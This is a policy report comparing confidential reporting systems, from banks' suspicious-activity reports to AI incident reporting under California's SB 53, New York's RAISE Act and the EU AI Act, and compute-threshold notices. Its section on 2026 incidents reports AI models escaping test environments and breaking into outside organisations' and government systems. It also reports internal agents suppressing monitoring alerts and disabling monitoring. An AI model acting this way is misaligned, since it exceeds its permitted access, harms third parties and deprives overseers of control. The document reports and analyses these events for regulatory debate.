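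Evidence from Italy shows that pressure can also improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after the authorities inspected them. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point. The Italian inspectors may not have reached that point.

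The model's weakest part is its assumption about what a report conveys. A real SAR names people and describes what they did, and investigators can search for a name. A million extra reports about other people therefore do little harm to a search for a known suspect, but they make it much harder to find unknown criminals by reading through new reports. Extra reports thus do most of their damage to the use of SARs for finding new suspects, where SARs already seem weakest.

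Secrecy probably encourages banks to file too many reports. A bank that reports an innocent customer faces no complaint, because the customer never finds out, and no lawsuit, because the law protects it. FinCEN has recently made it a little easier not to file. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* reports that banks no longer have to document that decision. In Takáts's terms, this should reduce defensive reporting, but it may also leave bank examiners with less evidence when a bank ignores something it should have reported.

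### What the FinCEN Files revealed

In September 2020, journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs that BuzzFeed News had obtained and shared with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). They were an unusual selection, less than 0.02% of the SARs filed between 2011 and 2017. BuzzFeed News' *The FinCEN Files By The (Very Big) Numbers* explains that officials had gathered them for law-enforcement agencies and for congressional committees investigating the 2016 election. The leaked SARs can therefore show that a problem existed, but not how common it was.

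The most damaging revelations concerned banks that had promised to reform. In 2012 HSBC admitted laundering at least $881 million for Latin American drug cartels. It paid $1.9 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after five years if the bank kept its promises. During those five years, HSBC moved money for suspected Russian launderers and for a Ponzi scheme under investigation in several countries, according to ICIJ's *Global banks defy U.S. crackdowns by serving oligarchs, criminals and terrorists*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2017.

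HSBC replied that the government had seen reports from an independent monitor before deciding. The public had not seen those reports, and a US appeals court had ruled in July 2017 that a monitor's report on the bank should stay sealed. Without the leak, outsiders would have known only that HSBC had made promises and that the authorities were satisfied.

Some of the leaked reports were candid. In September 2014 a New York jury found Jordan's Arab Bank liable for supporting terrorism, a verdict that an appeals court later overturned because of flawed jury instructions. Staff at Standard Chartered told FinCEN that the bank had handled transactions for Arab Bank's customers until a few days after the verdict, and flagged "potential terrorist financing". According to a second report, almost $12 million more had gone through by February 2016. A bank would be unlikely to publish this, so the leak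 supports the claim that secrecy encourages frankness. It also shows that a bank can report its suspicions and carry on doing business.

Other reports were of much lower quality. ICIJ found that in half of them, the bank lacked information about at least one of the parties. The median report was filed 166 days after the transaction, which would have given a launderer nearly six months' head start. That delay doesn't necessarily break the 30-day rule, because the 30 days start when the bank detects the problem.

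Some banks filed suspicious-activity reports only after reading the news, so the confidential system partly depended on journalists who had no access to it. In 2015, JPMorgan's staff tried to find the owner of a company called ABSI Enterprises after a Russian website linked a similarly named company to an alleged mafia boss. By then, ABSI's transactions through the bank totaled more than $1 billion.

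The leak also exposed people who had not been convicted of anything, and FinCEN had warned before publication that it could compromise investigations and endanger people. Outsiders can hardly judge whether it did, since they would rarely hear of a case that failed because the leak had alerted a suspect. In 2021 a court sentenced Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a FinCEN official who had given SARs to a BuzzFeed reporter, to six months in prison.

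### Trading on stolen filings

Criminals can also steal a regulator's records. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to send the SEC their public filings. Companies could send a test version first to check that it would go through, and some of these tests contained real profit figures that investors had not yet seen.

In January 2019, US prosecutors described one of the thefts. A company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016, and the hackers had copied it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader working with them bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record profits, and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a gain of more than $270,000. The SEC accused the group of trading ahead of at least 157 announcements and making at least $4.1 million.

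The information had to stay secret for only half an hour, but the SEC failed to protect it for even that long. The SEC also didn't need it, since a company could have tested the system with made-up numbers. The SEC told the public about the break-in in September 2017, over a year after the first trades. An AI regulator would hold secrets, such as the details of an unrepaired weakness, that stay valuable for much longer than a profit figure. The simplest protection is to collect only the information it needs.

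### Who may look up a company's owners

Criminals often hold money through companies whose official papers name only a lawyer or another company. An ownership register records the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The EU treats a stake of more than 25% as a sign of ownership.

A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone look up a company's owners. The public could see an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and the size of the stake, but not a home address. Owners could ask for an exemption if publication would expose them to a serious risk such as kidnapping or blackmail.

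Public access allowed uses that officials had not planned. Luxembourg's register let people search by company but not by person. The French newspaper Le Monde copied the whole register and rebuilt it so that reporters could search by name. The resulting OpenLux investigation, published in February 2021, reported companies with links to the Italian mafia and the Russian underworld. In Britain, where the register is also public, the campaign group Global Witness analysed it in 2018 and found more than 4,000 owners recorded as under two years old. Most were presumably typing errors, but no official had corrected them.

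A businessman and a company challenged Luxembourg's register in court. The businessman argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. On 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that general public access was invalid. It accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion into private life, but found that this intrusion went further than strictly necessary:

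- An unlimited number of people could learn about someone's wealth and investments, including people with no interest in preventing crime.
- Once somebody had downloaded the data, the owner had little defence against misuse.
- The European Commission had argued that it was hard to define who had a "legitimate interest" in looking. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify letting everybody in.

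The court added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. But Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public the same day, which shut out journalists as well. Luxembourg soon made arrangements for the press, while journalists in the Netherlands had to wait more than two years. France kept its register open until mid-2024, then began requiring applications.

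A 2024 directive tried to make access more uniform. Journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering are presumed to have a legitimate interest. Registers have 12 working days to answer a first application, and approval normally lasts three years and is valid in other member states. Owners can ask what kinds of people have looked them up, but registers must not identify journalists. Otherwise a criminal could find out that a reporter was investigating him, just as a customer who learned of a SAR would know he was under suspicion. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

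The new rules may work nearly as well as a public register for a journalist who already suspects a company. They are less suited to projects like OpenLux, which searched the entire register for patterns, because an approved reader who can open only one entry at a time has to know in advance where to look.

The United States chose much narrower access from the start. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, just over three months after the FinCEN Files, though the House had approved an earlier version in 2019. GAO explains that most US jurisdictions do not ask for a company's beneficial owners when it is created. The act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN.

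| Reader | EU, 2018 directive | EU, 2024 directive | US, as planned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and other authorities | Yes | Yes | Federal agencies on request; state and local police with a court's permission |
| Banks checking a customer | Yes | Yes | With the customer's consent |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Yes, like anyone else | After approval | No |
| Everyone else | Yes | Only with a legitimate interest, such as a planned business deal | No |

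The register was closed to the public, but its opponents objected to handing over the information at all. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* describes many lawsuits and heavy opposition from industry, including the accountants' professional body. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the companies that had been due to report, and in August 2026 it made the exemption for US businesses permanent (Sanneh 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*).

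Few people had used the register by then. GAO found that FinCEN had completed only the first of five planned phases of access, which covered six federal law-enforcement agencies. Their searches dropped sharply in October 2024, five months before the exemption, and stayed low until at least March 2026. FinCEN attributed the drop to the lawsuits, changes to the programme and the new rule. Three of the six agencies left the pilot. Banks, which had hoped to check their customers against the register, never got access.

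## AI incident reports to California, New York and the EU

California requires developers of the largest AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU already requires such reports for the largest models and will later require them for AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Officials can read these reports but the public can't, as with suspicious-activity reports.

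In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. California's law did not require the companies to report any of these intrusions, and most of what the public knows about the intrusions comes from the companies.

### What California collects

The reporting duty in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes the computing used to refine a model after its first training run.

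A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a death or injury results.
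- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The first three kinds of incident therefore require harm to have already happened, so only the fourth can cover a near miss.

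Cal OES has to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company. The law does not require logs, a cause or a remedy, all of which appeared in the invented hospital supplier's report. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries cover a period that outsiders can hardly observe, because a company may use a powerful model for months before any customer sees it.

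Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### What leaves the office

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. The reporting section, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES or the attorney general share reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. It does not list other AI developers as recipients.

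From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymising them may be hard, because few companies train models above California's threshold and the press follows those companies closely. If the first report covers two incidents, readers may be able to guess which companies were involved unless the office leaves out nearly everything except the number of incidents. The same task would be easy with banks' suspicious-activity reports, because there are millions of them.

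SB 53 makes other documents public. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, as they could with Tesla's crash narratives.

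Outsiders have already used these public commitments to challenge a company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and the group alleged that it had not done so for its Astra models. The allegation may be wrong, but anyone can compare what OpenAI promised with what it published, which nobody outside government can do for incident reports.

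### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows much of California's text. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the same four pieces of information from developers and also exempts their reports from public-records requests, but it sets a deadline of only 72 hours. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

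The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for developers to delay the deadline by putting off that determination, which companies can do to some extent with Form 8-K.

New York's regulator has to agree to any unusual schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas California lets the developer decide. Both states allow a developer to follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the state has accepted that rule as strict enough. New York would still receive a copy of each federal report, but California's law doesn't require one, so Cal OES could end up with fewer reports.

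The new office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the office opened its portal for developers on 10 November. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives private individuals no right to sue. The office's first yearly report is due in 2028 and must include any changes the office recommends to the law.

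AI developers have less reason than banks to over-report, since a $1 million penalty is small for a company the size of Anthropic. The definition of an incident is also narrow, so the states are more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

### The EU's two reporting duties

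The EU's AI Act has one set of reporting rules for high-risk systems and another for the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI built into some regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that illegally rejected disabled applicants could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

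Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, reports to the national authority where the incident happened. Its deadline depends on the harm:

- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious incidents.

These deadlines are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect their inquiry into the cause. California's reporting section has no such rule for preserving evidence.

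Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information and issue warnings.

The second duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model above its computing threshold. Article 55 requires them to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category with no direct equivalent in SB 53.

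An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little practical effect before then, because it requires reports only for high-risk systems. The duties for the largest models began in August 2025.

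| | California | New York | EU: high-risk systems | EU: largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers | Providers |
| Who reads | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

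The invented hospital supplier would probably not have to report its leak under any of these rules. It used an AI agent but did not train the model, and sorting delivery emails is not one of the EU's high-risk purposes. But in the EU, it would have to report the leak to the data-protection authority, normally within 72 hours.

### Lists of high-risk systems

The AI Act also provides for a public, searchable database of high-risk systems. A provider has to register its system before putting it on the market. The entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, a basic description of how it works, the countries where it is available and whether the provider has withdrawn it. The database doesn't include incident reports, so readers won't be able to learn from it whether a system has harmed anyone.

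Public authorities have to register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies generally don't. A rejected job applicant could look up a hiring tool and read what it is for, but still not know whether the employer had used it.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section with fewer details, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Secrecy can stop suspects from learning how to avoid detection, but it also prevents lawyers and researchers from examining systems whose mistakes could send someone to prison or back across a border. Still, unlike surgeons who searched the FDA's device database, readers will know that the public list is incomplete, because the Act openly provides for the closed section.

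Because the high-risk duties were postponed, companies won't have to fill the database before December 2027. California's experience with a similar list suggests that some entries will be missing even then.

California law requires the state's technology department to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. In 2025 the agencies reported none. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) found that they reported six in 2026, including systems they should have declared the year before.

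The department depends on each agency to recognise its own systems as high-risk. The EU will similarly depend on providers, who avoid many duties if they decide their systems aren't high-risk. Publishing the list of high-risk systems helps catch omissions only if a reader already knows about a system that should be on it.

### The intrusion that California's law did not cover

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The main model involved was for internal use only.

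*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Their decision is understandable given the law's definitions. No deaths or physical injuries were reported, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The known harm was also far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion.

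The category for deceptive models comes closest, since the models got past their developer's controls. But SB 53 requires that they did so by deceiving the developer, and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that escapes a test and attacks another company arguably meets the second condition. Deception is harder to show, because a model can get past a control without misleading anyone.

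An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have covered the incident. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an event that raised the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own or the developer's controls failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the choice a mistake.

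*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of them triggered California's law. The EU's reporting duty for the largest models might cover more incidents because its code of practice includes cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, so it is less clear how it applies to an unreleased research model. Any report to the AI Office would be confidential.

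### What the companies told the public

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin checking its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

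The earliest intrusion dated from April. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. These victims learned what had happened because a different company had publicly admitted something similar.

A confidential report from OpenAI to Cal OES might not have had this effect. The office could have sent the report to other public bodies, but SB 53 has no procedure for warning other developers. Officials could perhaps have issued a general warning without revealing confidential information, but Anthropic would have depended on someone at Cal OES realising that other companies might have the same problem.

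A shorter deadline would not have helped either, because California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours both start only when the developer knows or has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. Most of the delay came from the roughly three months in which nobody had looked. After Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, it notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July and published three days later, well within California's deadline.

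Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, which its AI agents had missed when they scanned the original 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Under a law that required only an initial report, California could have been left with an incorrect count of incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported one case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

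The full extent of OpenAI's problem took longer to emerge. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not give a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. The company published the 38-page report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

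More disclosures followed in September, including those covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by the end of the month, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations that its models had got past their security, might have disrupted their services or had affected them in some other way. The public also learned that OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

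OpenAI classified these events by its own criteria. According to SiliconANGLE, the company treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and quickly made it public. It saw its models' activity on a wiki as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, which it had already been documenting in its research. OpenAI may have made this distinction in good faith, but the operator of an affected website has little reason to look for incidents in a company's research papers, so the classification partly determined who found out.

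### What the attorney general wanted to know

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used his general powers to seek information SB 53 had not supplied. In late September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation he had announced the month before. Duball reports that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

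The attorney general can subpoena logs and internal messages that SB 53's four-part report would not include, but first has to suspect a problem and know what to ask for. In this case, OpenAI's announcement of the breach gave the attorney general a starting point.

Other states also sought information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model in July, whereas OpenAI describes it as internal-only. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so the difference affects whether one was due. An incident report would at least have shown officials whether the model was in internal use, which is one of the four items it must include.

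On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he argues makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) adds that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

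In the complaint, Bonta also argues that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office. It also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to SB 53's fourth category than the Hugging Face attack does, but to qualify it would still have to involve deception and materially increase catastrophic risk. Because of the public-records exemption, outsiders cannot request any report OpenAI may have filed about it.

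The lawsuit may make more evidence public. The two sides can demand documents from each other, and court filings are normally public unless a judge seals them. OpenAI could ask the judge to seal filings, as the government and HSBC successfully did with the monitor's report on the bank.

### The case for keeping reports confidential

Confidentiality protects the victims as well as the developer. In July, Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into, and promised to release only one, lightly redacted. Those organisations had just learned of the intrusions and were still fixing the damage. If a law had forced Anthropic to publish full logs at once, other attackers could have used them to find targets.

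A short deadline also works better if the first report is confidential. After 72 hours, a developer may know little about what caused the incident, and its first guess may be wrong. Engineers can more safely share an uncertain theory with a regulator than publish it, particularly when an attorney general is already preparing a lawsuit.

SB 53 protects engineers from the public more than from prosecutors. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can pass incident reports to other agencies. Aviation systems that encourage pilots to admit mistakes usually promise more than secrecy, such as limits on punishment. SB 53's reporting section makes no comparable promise to an AI developer that files a frank report.

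Developers also want to protect trade secrets. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The trade-secret argument is stronger for training data, which a company may have spent years collecting, than for the fact that a model attacked someone. But a description of the attack could still reveal something about how the company trains or tests its models.

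Critics object that the exemption covers the entire report. Bot Mutiny's account of the New York law emphasises that the public will get only anonymised totals, and not until 2028. The reasons for hiding a log or an unfixed weakness do not obviously apply to the date of an incident or the developer's name. Regulators could publish those two details sooner and hold back the rest, much as FINRA does with large bond trades.

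Complete secrecy also makes it hard to check the regulator. If Cal OES received a serious report and ignored it, the main public evidence of the report might be one more incident in the yearly total that the office itself compiles. Legislators could ask for more, but they would first need to suspect a problem. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general about serious dangers, but their reports are exempt from public-records requests too.

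The Hugging Face case does not show whether a legal duty to report would have replaced voluntary disclosure or added to it, because the case fell outside California's definition of an incident and no confidential report was required. If the definition had been wider but the same people could read the reports, Cal OES would have learned of the incident sooner. OpenAI might then have filed privately and announced less, or it might have done both, since SB 53 allows a developer to publish the facts as well as report them.

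### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August, a month after announcing the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

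It proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, in which the model's conduct must be capable of getting past a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and so would the intrusions that Anthropic found. An agent that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI would not, because no third party was involved. An agent that only made someone's website unavailable would probably not qualify either, even though OpenAI sends notices about such cases.

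OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it became law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that the company's new request for regulation could protect its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same controls. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused considerable cost and delay, so it has a commercial reason to want the rules to apply to everyone. Monitoring models during training may still be a good idea. Anthropic's incidents also happened during testing.

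*Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, defends the general design of SB 53. It argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, so they should make companies disclose evidence and then check it. It also argues that California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have an interest in it. One writer has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI.

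The state published its own recommendations on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It proposes to:

- expand the reporting of safety incidents;
- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
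- require verified plans for shutting models down, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

These measures go much further than OpenAI's request. The testing would build on two recently signed laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. California would depend less on a developer to notice an incident and decide that it was serious enough to report, because outside testers would be present during development.

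The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The Legislature and the next governor will have to decide what counts as an incident and who may read the reports. They could use the first anonymised yearly report from Cal OES to see how many incidents met the existing definition.

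## Reports on computing power used to train AI

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, gives a rough idea of what the model can do. The EU requires developers to notify it when a model's training compute passes a set threshold. The United States had a similar requirement for little more than a year, until January 2025.

The main argument for keeping compute reports confidential is that they could reveal strategic information to rival companies and governments. Some theorists also think that rivals who know each other's progress take more risks.

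### Counting operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate the number of operations, and suggest two formulas. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the most operations a chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum the chip reaches in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so U is well below 100%.

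Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The other formula estimates C from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For most large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes another four. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same total that Meta published.

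The main difficulty in reporting training compute is deciding what to include. The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate. Because of that last exclusion, a developer can report a low total for a small model that has gained much of a large one's ability.

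The estimate also only has to be accurate to within 30%. The developer in the example could report 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> if the true figure were anywhere between about 2.2 and 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Why laws use compute as a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that compute thresholds rely on models' tendency to be more capable when trained with more compute. Developers have to reserve the chips in advance, so before training starts they know roughly how much compute they will use. A regulator can therefore get a warning months before anyone can test the finished model.

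A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because dangerous models may fall below the threshold. A December 2026 post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, often considerably less. A reply points out that the claim covers only most of the Claude models released that year, so the most capable ones may have used more. Still, models that advanced the frontier could apparently stay under the figure that California and New York use to define a frontier developer.

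### What a rival could work out

A rival who saw only the total of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> could estimate what the training run cost. The run would take 216 million chip-hours at the example's speed and utilisation. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is $432 million, not counting staff, research or failed runs.

The rival could not tell from the total how many chips the developer has. The same total could come from 50,000 chips running for 180 days or 200,000 running for 45. But if the report also gave the start and end dates, and the rival guessed that the chips were H100s running at 30% to 50% of their maximum, it would estimate that the cluster had between 80,000 and 133,000 chips. A developer with newer chips, each two and a half times as fast, would need only 40,000 at the original 40%.

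A location would let the rival check these guesses against satellite pictures and electricity permits. It would also show a hostile state which building to spy on or sabotage.

Dates also help predict a release. If training ends in March and the developer's last two models each came out four months after training, the rival might expect the next one in July. A notice sent when a run crosses a threshold would come much earlier. The example cluster performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day, so it passes 10<sup>25</sup> on the third day and 10<sup>26</sup> on the 29th, with two months of training left.

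Even with all of this, the rival would not know how the developer trained the model or what data it used. It also couldn't tell how big the model was. In the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters used more compute than one with 3.8 billion because it trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

The total may reveal the most later, when rivals can compare it with the finished model's test scores. A company that needed three times as much compute for the same scores would learn that a much better method exists, though not what it is. A low figure can therefore reveal more than a high one. Anthropic's statement showed every competitor that a company could advance the frontier with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or fewer.

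### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first federal duty to report large training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found.

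The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, exactly what the example's 100,000 chips could reach. These reports would have been more useful to a hostile state than the model reports, since they amounted to a list of the country's most important AI sites.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. Every quarter, companies would have had to report the large training runs and computing clusters they planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions about them. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report at first. Their answers would have been confidential, so the public would not have seen the totals or the locations.

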